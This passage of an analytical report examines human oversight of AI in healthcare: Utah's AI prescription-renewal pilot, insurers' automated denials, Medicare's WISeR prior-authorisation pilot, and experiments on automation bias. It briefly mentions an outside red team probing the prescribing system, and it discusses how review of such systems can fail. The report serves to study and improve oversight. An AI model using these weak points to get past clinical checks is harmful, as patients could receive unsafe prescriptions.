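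On Mills's scale, the physician is an approver in phase one and an observer after that. The decision therefore passes to the AI system at the start of phase two, when its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required", but this was planned only for later phases.

The office has since tightened the first step. It now sorts the drugs into groups, and a group moves to phase two only after 250 renewals within that group and with the office's approval. Under the original rule, unsupervised renewals of blood thinners could have begun after 250 patients, most of them renewing blood-pressure tablets.

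The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it doesn't set a pass mark. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

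Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The original term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office. The office does not appear to have announced a move to phase two.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

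For every 1,000 requests, the AI system recommended 720 renewals. The first physician accepted about 655 of them and questioned 65. The second agreed with the AI system in about 43 of those 65 cases, which leaves about 22 renewals that neither physician would have approved on the information available.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because only the renewals that the first physician questioned went to a second one. The second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If physicians had objected to 9% of renewals at random, the second physician would have upheld about 9% of the objections. The second physician upheld about a third, so some of these renewals were probably doubtful, unless the second physician was deferring to the first.

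Neither figure would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion, although the two companies may count agreement differently. The State of Utah used a less demanding comparison in slides for the medical licensing board, reporting that physicians agreed with the AI system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about typical cases, but it doesn't rule out rare mistakes that a physician would not make.

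Physicians considered about 87 (31%) of the 280 escalations per 1,000 requests overly cautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing to see that happen", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An unnecessary escalation may delay someone's medicine. But the physicians' agreement with the current system is little evidence that they would agree with the additional approvals a retuned system would make.

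The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if its system advances. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not have known the patient had it. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The office has commissioned an independent evaluation, which could correct for the physicians' ties to Doctronic but will have to look beyond the system's notes to find what it failed to ask.

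### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose phase one ends without a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit used earlier for bank validation, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is very close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

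After 250 cases without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,000 such cases, it is 0.3%. At that rate, a system handling 100,000 renewals a year would make 300 serious errors a year, and a clean record in phase two could not rule this out.

The new rule for drug groups matters because of this bound. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have only 25. Even if none of those 25 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors in that group could be as high as about 11%.

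These limits assume that the cases are independent, which they may not be. The original agreement counted patients, but the revised rule counts prescriptions, and Doctronic reports that many users return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If the system makes a mistake about the kidney disease of a patient with three renewals, it may get all three wrong, so 250 prescriptions can provide less evidence than 250 patients.

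The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, a clean record of 250 cases is consistent with a true serious-error rate as high as 2.4%. The bound applies only to the version of the system that physicians reviewed and to the kind of patients who used it. People who volunteer for an AI pilot may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

### When a physician's review is worth its cost

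Reviewing every renewal uses up the physician time that the pilot is supposed to save. As a simple rule, review is worthwhile when it costs less than the reduction in the error rate multiplied by the loss from each error. If a review costs $20 and lowers the rate of serious errors by 0.1 percentage points, reviewing 1,000 renewals costs $20,000 and prevents one serious error, so review is worthwhile if that error would do more harm than that. A hospital stay could easily cost $20,000, while a week on a slightly outdated dose usually would not.

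Combining this rule with the rule of three shows how much evidence it takes to drop review safely. Review cannot remove more errors than the system makes, so it isn't worth its cost if the error rate is below the cost of a review divided by the loss per error. To be 95% confident of that, the state would need more than 3 × (loss ÷ cost) clean cases. With a $20 review and a $20,000 loss, that is 3,000 cases, more than twice as many as phases one and two combined under the original agreement. With a $1 million loss, it is 150,000. Regulators might reasonably accept less than 95% confidence when delays also harm patients, but 1,250 clean cases would not establish whether review is worth its cost.

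Moving from full review to a sample doesn't change the break-even point. Reviewing 10% of renewals costs a tenth as much and catches about a tenth as many errors. Sampling is mainly a way to find out whether the system is getting worse, and it is slow. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and a faulty update raises its serious error rate to 1%. Physicians who review 5% of renewals see 50 a month, so they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one error in the first month. That chance would take six months to reach 95%, by which time about 60 patients would have received a bad renewal. Doctronic also has a language model check every conversation, which could reveal the problem sooner unless the checker has the same fault.

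The break-even rule counts errors as separate events, but one bad update can harm many patients in the same week, before anyone has time to react. The rule also omits the sound renewals that a reviewer delays or refuses, which can leave patients without medicine. Finally, it adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. Doctronic pays for the review while patients suffer the harm, so the company will review as much as it should only if it expects to pay for that harm.

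### The medical board's objection

The state's Medical Licensing Board, which advises on physician licensing, learned of the programme after it went live. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

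The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before its launch, and that the office could change or cancel it if it missed safety benchmarks. The physician reviews were a good reason not to panic, but they did not address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once they stopped. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that the message had been "no, you don't have a say in it", in a story ABC News ran as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). According to the same story, none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

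The strongest clinical criticism concerned missing records. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but doesn't reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a video appointment, according to its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). It instead required Doctronic only to recommend one or the other and note why a patient declines.

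They argued mainly that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Missed medication also does harm, including an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to the memorandum.

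This is the right comparison, because a patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug. Officials conceded, though, that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease. They were less convincing when they argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records would help most. The list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum's own examples of useful records include kidney tests for patients on metformin and liver tests for those on statins.

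The board and its pharmacy counterpart did influence the details. After their members raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed extra checks for several. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and pass any positive answer to a physician. The patient would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. The office also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

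Bank supervisors would recognise this as a partial form of effective challenge. The board had the expertise and independence to criticise the system, and enough standing to get parts of it changed but not to stop it. Its members now meet the office regularly in a working group that discusses new proposals before approval.

In a separate test, an outside red team deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the team had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops, rules the system cannot override, prevented it from dispensing controlled substances. The office also reported no serious safety incidents by then.

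Excluding controlled substances removes the drugs people have most reason to lie to get. However, the office's focus on typical users doesn't show how the system would respond to someone who invents a medical history. The physicians' agreement rates don't show this either, because a reviewer may see the same invented history.

### Who pays for a bad renewal

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memorandum, officials objected that Doctronic was, in practice, exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. They proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

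Such a cap would weaken the company's financial reason to review renewals. If a court enforced it at $200, and reviews prevented one serious error per 1,000 renewals, each $20 review would save Doctronic an average of 20 cents in damages. A patient harmed by an error could still lose $20,000 or more. Only the contract with the state, or concern for its patients and reputation, would then give the company a reason to keep reviewing.

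Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reported. Utah has since become more explicit. Its published policy requires companies in the sandbox to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

An earlier developer, IDx, also accepted this responsibility. It took on liability for the performance of its system, IDx-DR, and carried malpractice insurance. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, it became the first device the agency had authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

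IDx had also tested the device in a prospective trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, with pass marks fixed in advance. An independent centre graded images of their eyes for comparison. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the device identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease, against a pass mark of 85%, and correctly cleared about 90% of the others, against a pass mark of 82.5%.

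The FDA knew that the device would miss roughly one in eight patients with the disease, and could weigh that against the fact that many people with diabetes had no eye examination at all. Utah began without a comparable figure for renewals, and the reviewers who are supposed to supply one work for the company. A trial would be harder to design for renewals, though. Experts can grade a photograph of a retina, but whether a patient should stay on the same dose of lisinopril may depend on facts nobody has recorded.

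Doctronic also may not have sought the FDA's permission, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had. The company regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, whereas the FDA regulates medical devices. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But a state sandbox can only waive state rules, so the FDA could still stop the pilot if it changed its position.

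### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The system assesses photographs of an adult's face and answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments that clinicians have approved in advance. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

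A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The office's general description of such pilots is stricter in places. It calls for two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and for at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops before a system can advance.

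By the rule of three, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean cases, or 0.6% after 500. Nolla's system would therefore start to act alone on less evidence than Doctronic's, even though choosing a treatment is usually harder than continuing one. The lower stakes partly justify this, because a badly chosen acne cream is more likely to irritate someone's skin than to put them in hospital.

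The liability terms are also firmer than Doctronic's were. Utah's agreement with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The state reviews those terms before launch.

Utah has approved two more pilots, which had not begun by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. In pilots such as Nolla's and Expect Fitness's, the company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then return to reviewing every case.

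## Health insurers and Medicare: machine recommendations and clinician sign-off

Doctronic's system in Utah can renew a prescription or pass the patient to a physician, but it can't make the final decision to refuse a renewal. Health insurers also use software to decide what they won't pay for. A wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated or in debt, so insurers usually have a clinician sign refusals. Cigna, UnitedHealth and Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, have all used systems in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician formally decides.

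### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks claims after treatment. For certain tests and procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify payment. If the diagnosis on a claim isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors signed these refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

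At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending three minutes on each would take 15,000 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the treatment has already taken place. Both points are reasonable, although the patient may still get the bill. PxDx is probably too simple to count as a model under the American bank guidance, but human review can evidently fail even with software this simple.

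Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that patients sued Cigna and that the company was still fighting the case in September 2026. Potter, a former Cigna executive, now campaigns against the industry's practices.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. The company used it in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which the government pays private insurers to cover people. Medicare's rules already required a physician or other qualified professional to review a refusal made on medical grounds.

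Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override patients' doctors, knowing that about 90% of appeals succeeded but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

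UnitedHealth said the suit had no merit. It said nH Predict helps staff tell families and care providers what care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. Those decisions, the company said, follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, make this harder to accept. Potter reports that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who face discipline for departing from a prediction will treat it as more than guidance.

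An accurate prediction could still be the wrong basis for a refusal. If similar patients stay 19 days on average, many of them will need longer, and the average doesn't show whether Lokken was one of them. The bank that priced a five-year loan with a one-year default rate made a similar mistake.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract, Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the patients' lawyers in *Plaintiffs’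 Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

### What successful appeals show

The 90% figure in the lawsuit is the share of appeals that succeeded, but many people have mistaken it for how often nH Predict is wrong.

The reversal rate on appeal is not enough on its own to show what share of an insurer's denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 10 and win 8, a reversal rate of 80%. If the appeals all reached the right answer, 8 of those 10 denials were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 990, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those 990 were all right, to 99.8%, if they were all wrong.

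If patients appeal a of n denials and win r, the share of wrong denials lies between r/n and (n − a + r)/n. The range shrinks as more people appeal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least about 10% of all denials, or some 300,000, were overturned. The alleged figures for nH Predict show a higher reversal rate but far fewer appeals, so they establish only that at least 0.18% of denials were wrong.

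People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, which would make 80% too high for the rest. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless, because an appeal may supply a missing record.

An insurer could learn much more by checking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose independent clinicians review 200 of the 990 without knowing the original outcome and judge that 30 should have been approvals. That is 15% of the sample, so the true share among the 990 is probably between 10% and 20%.

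### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Private insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely done so. In 2023 the requirement applied to less than 1% of its spending on doctors' services and other outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

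On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers 13 types of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS assigned a different company to each of the six states in the pilot. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

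Suppose a Medicare patient in Ohio needs an injection for back pain. Her doctor sends the medical notes to Innovaccer, which checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants companies like Innovaccer to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review any refusal. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises an answer within three days, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with the company's clinician. She can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

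CMS therefore lets insurers delegate approvals to an AI system but requires them to involve a human in refusals. This division is sensible if the main danger is that patients miss care they need. It protects patients less well from unnecessary procedures, because nobody has to review those the software approves.

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS's launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Bair prefers to call WISeR "AI-assisted" because clinicians take part (*AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, 2026). Which description is more accurate depends on how often the clinicians disagree with the software, and CMS does not appear to have published that figure.

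### A launch with unfinished software

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot, including any tests of the companies' AI for accuracy or bias. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the about 1,000 pages of records that EFF published in September.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was missing some functions and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, and Innovaccer responded that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Ohio's pilot therefore began before there was a complete system to validate.

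EFF found that the companies missed the three-day limit on many requests in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

CMS noticed many of these problems and sent letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". It threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, whose online portal was still not working in late February. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and said its technical problems had not affected clinical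 review.

CMS did act as a forum here, in Bovens's sense. Patients were in a weaker position, because someone whose decision letter gives no reasons can't challenge the reasoning behind it.

Some of the most detailed figures on waiting times come from Washington State, in a report by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Cantwell opposes WISeR, but her report uses data from the state's hospital association and the University of Washington's medical system. The university's doctors waited an average of 15–20 days for an answer. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange took four to eight weeks.

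### How much of the harm came from AI

The Cantwell report includes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. WISeR refused him an injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise.

Several things went wrong for him, and AI may have had little to do with most of them. He needed permission because CMS had introduced prior authorisation, which would have delayed him somewhat even with excellent human reviewers. The first answer took more than three weeks instead of three days, which points to poor administration. The public record doesn't show whether the refusal came from a bad AI recommendation that a clinician accepted, a clinician's own mistake or a missing document.

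Most of the documented problems look administrative. Unfinished software, unsent letters and a portal that did not open would cause delays under any method of review. In Washington, Virtix let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so a request could stall when that person was on holiday. Doctors in Ohio reported some of the most distressing waits, with patients in tears. Innovaccer had planned to approve everything there until its software was ready, so an AI system that recommended too many refusals probably did not cause the early delays.

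AI still contributed indirectly to these failures. CMS built the pilot around technology companies and launched it before all their products worked. A slower start with human reviewers might have avoided some of the delays.

Complaints about the refusals could implicate the AI more directly. Hospitals in Washington said that many refusals were inconsistent with clinical criteria and gave no clear reasons. In Texas, however, the companies' clinicians may have been reviewing requests properly. Medicare Policy Initiative cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there received initial approval, and that the figure rose to 84% after a physician's review. Out of every 1,000 requests, physicians therefore approved about 220 of the 380 that had not been approved initially, or 58%. If this was the review CMS requires before a refusal, the physicians were far from rubber-stamping the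 initial results.

Such a high rate of disagreement also suggests that the first stage was poor at identifying which requests to refuse, or that CMS and Cohere Health meant it to send every doubtful case to a person. It does not show whether the remaining 160 refusals were right. Medicare Advantage insurers often approve more than 90% of requests, but WISeR covers services that CMS chose because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate is not surprising.

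### What happened to treatment

In February 2026 the health research organisation KFF predicted that WISeR would have a modest effect in its first year. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that about 207,500 of the 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare in the six states had received one of the targeted services in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on these services, mostly because their average price had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Prior authorisation does not lower prices, but CMS separately capped what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide and expected the cap to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

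The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and their colleagues compared use of the targeted services in the six states with use elsewhere, from two years before the launch until six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the pilot, rather than some other trend in those states, probably caused the fall.

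Part of the effect was to prevent growth. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that, in raw terms, injections fell 7% in the pilot states and rose 14% elsewhere.

These results fit KFF's prediction for Medicare's budget, since cutting a small category of spending by a fifth still saves little. The effect on patients could be larger. If 15–20% of the 207,500 people went without, roughly 30,000 to 40,000 would be affected each year. But the reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors had learned what the companies wanted to see in a request.

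The study could not show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, which is the question the pilot depends on. It also compared states with and without WISeR, so it measured the combined effect of AI and prior authorisation. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS could randomly assign some requests to clinicians who do not see the software's recommendation and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who do.

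### Paying companies from the savings

CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings from its reviews. According to Hanson, the GAO found that CMS bases the payment on requests that do not lead to a paid claim. The company therefore earns money when a refusal stands but not when it approves a request.

A financial incentive to refuse care can distort decisions whether a person or a machine makes them. A company can save money and increase refusals without telling reviewers to reject sound requests. It can set its software to approve only perfect paperwork, hire so few clinicians that each has a minute per file, or be slow to return doctors' calls. Private insurers in Medicare Advantage have such an incentive because the government pays them a fixed amount per patient and they keep what they don't spend on care.

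The doctors asking for approval have a financial interest too, because traditional Medicare pays them for each service, which can encourage them to order more. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this while criticising WISeR in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. Paying the company a flat fee per review would remove its reward for refusing requests, but also much of its reason to look for waste.

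CMS replies that its payment rules discourage wrong refusals. It audits the companies' decisions, cuts their pay for inaccuracy and can remove a company that is often wrong. A company must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense and gets paid only once per patient, so it saves money by deciding correctly the first time. It also loses its payment if the patient later wins an appeal.

The pay cut for a low quality score is only 5–10%, according to records that EFF obtained, so a company could still profit from refusing requests it should approve. Suppose a company earns $200 for each refusal that stands and makes 1,000 justified refusals, for $200,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 requests and patients win 20 appeals, it has 1,180 paid refusals worth $236,000. After a 10% cut, it receives $212,400, which is $12,400 more than before, minus the cost of handling the extra refusals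 and resubmissions. If no one appeals and handling costs nothing, any increase in refusals above about 11% more than offsets a 10% cut, since 1.111 × 0.9 is about 1.

The appeal rule also has a gap. Patients can appeal a denied claim, but there is no claim until they have had the treatment. A patient who is refused must therefore get the treatment and risk having to pay for it before she can appeal. If she gives up instead, the company keeps its payment. Resubmitting avoids the risk of a bill but takes her doctor's time.

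The threat of removal is probably the strongest safeguard, because a company would lose far more than 10%. It works only if CMS's audits find wrong refusals, including those that no patient or doctor contested. Auditing a random sample of refusals would find them, and publishing the results would let outsiders judge the companies too.

In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on funding the WISeR pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. WISeR's temporary funding expires on 11 December, and Democrats, who led the repeal attempt, take control of both chambers in January.

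### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have written clinician review into law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when judging whether care is medically necessary, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on group data. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity and use independent judgement.

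These laws do not reach the systems that have caused the most controversy, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating traditional Medicare or the coverage decisions of Medicare Advantage insurers. The judge in the nH Predict case rejected several of the families' state-law claims for that reason, according to Midpage's summary of the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The laws in Texas and Arizona also don't protect patients in WISeR, which covers both states. Many large employers' health plans fall outside state insurance law too.

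Where the laws do apply, they could stop the worst practices. A Cigna doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have considered the patient's history, and a regulator could prove it from the computer's time records. But a regulator would find it much harder to challenge a doctor who opens the file, reads the software's summary for a minute and agrees with it. She has made the decision in the legal sense, even if automation bias means she would have accepted almost any recommendation.

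California requires insurers to check how well the tool performs, but not how well physicians catch its mistakes. An insurer could test its physicians by giving them some requests that clearly meet the criteria, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation to deny, and counting how many they approve. None of the three states requires such a test.

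## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Rules that allow AI to be used in serious decisions usually rely on a human reviewer to catch its mistakes. Several American states require a clinician to sign an insurer's refusals, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Some of the hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI show how well this safeguard performs. Reviewers catch some errors but also reject many correct recommendations, a problem that gets much less attention.

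### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the errors but overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, or 198. There are now 268 wrong decisions instead of 100, because she missed 70 errors and introduced 198.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e). When the system errs 1% of the time, f has to be below c/99. The table gives the highest value of f at which review does not add errors.

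| Share of errors caught | Limit if the system errs 1% of the time | Limit if the system errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 11.1% |

With a false-override rate of 2%, review of the more accurate system would add more errors than it removed, whatever the catch rate. Even a reviewer who caught all 100 errors would introduce 198 new ones. The original reviewer would still help with a system that got 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions wrong. She would correct 300 errors and wrongly overrule 180 correct decisions, leaving 880 errors. If the system erred 6.25% of the time, her review would leave the number of errors unchanged. As systems improve, reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling them.

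The same test is simpler for yes-or-no decisions, where review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. This reviewer was right in 30 of 228 overrides, or 13%. An organisation can estimate the share of overrides that are right by having someone re-examine a sample of them. American bank supervisors no longer discuss this kind of analysis in their guidance.

These sums count all errors as equally bad. Even though the review adds errors, it reduces total harm if each error the reviewer catches would have done more than 6.6 times as much harm as each one she introduces (198 ÷ 30). To be worthwhile, the review must also save enough harm to justify the cost of her time. Rules that require clinicians to review only refusals of care rely on this difference in harm, because a mistaken override then pays for an unnecessary treatment instead of denying a necessary one.

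### Automation bias

The best-known explanation for poor review is automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses the term to cover both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alert.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

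The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures therefore show how far wrong suggestions can mislead a radiologist, but they don't measure how often this happens at work. Real tools make fewer errors, so radiologists have fewer to catch but also less reason to stay alert.

Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists did harm by adopting its error in only 12 of them. This strict count excludes readings that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, but the result is still strong evidence against the idea that experts accept whatever a machine tells them.

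### Why people and AI together often do worse than AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

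The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, such as approving or refusing a loan. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

One experiment in the sample shows the pattern in two tasks tested with the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. This weakens the case for human review as a general safeguard, because organisations mostly want to delegate tasks that the machine does better.

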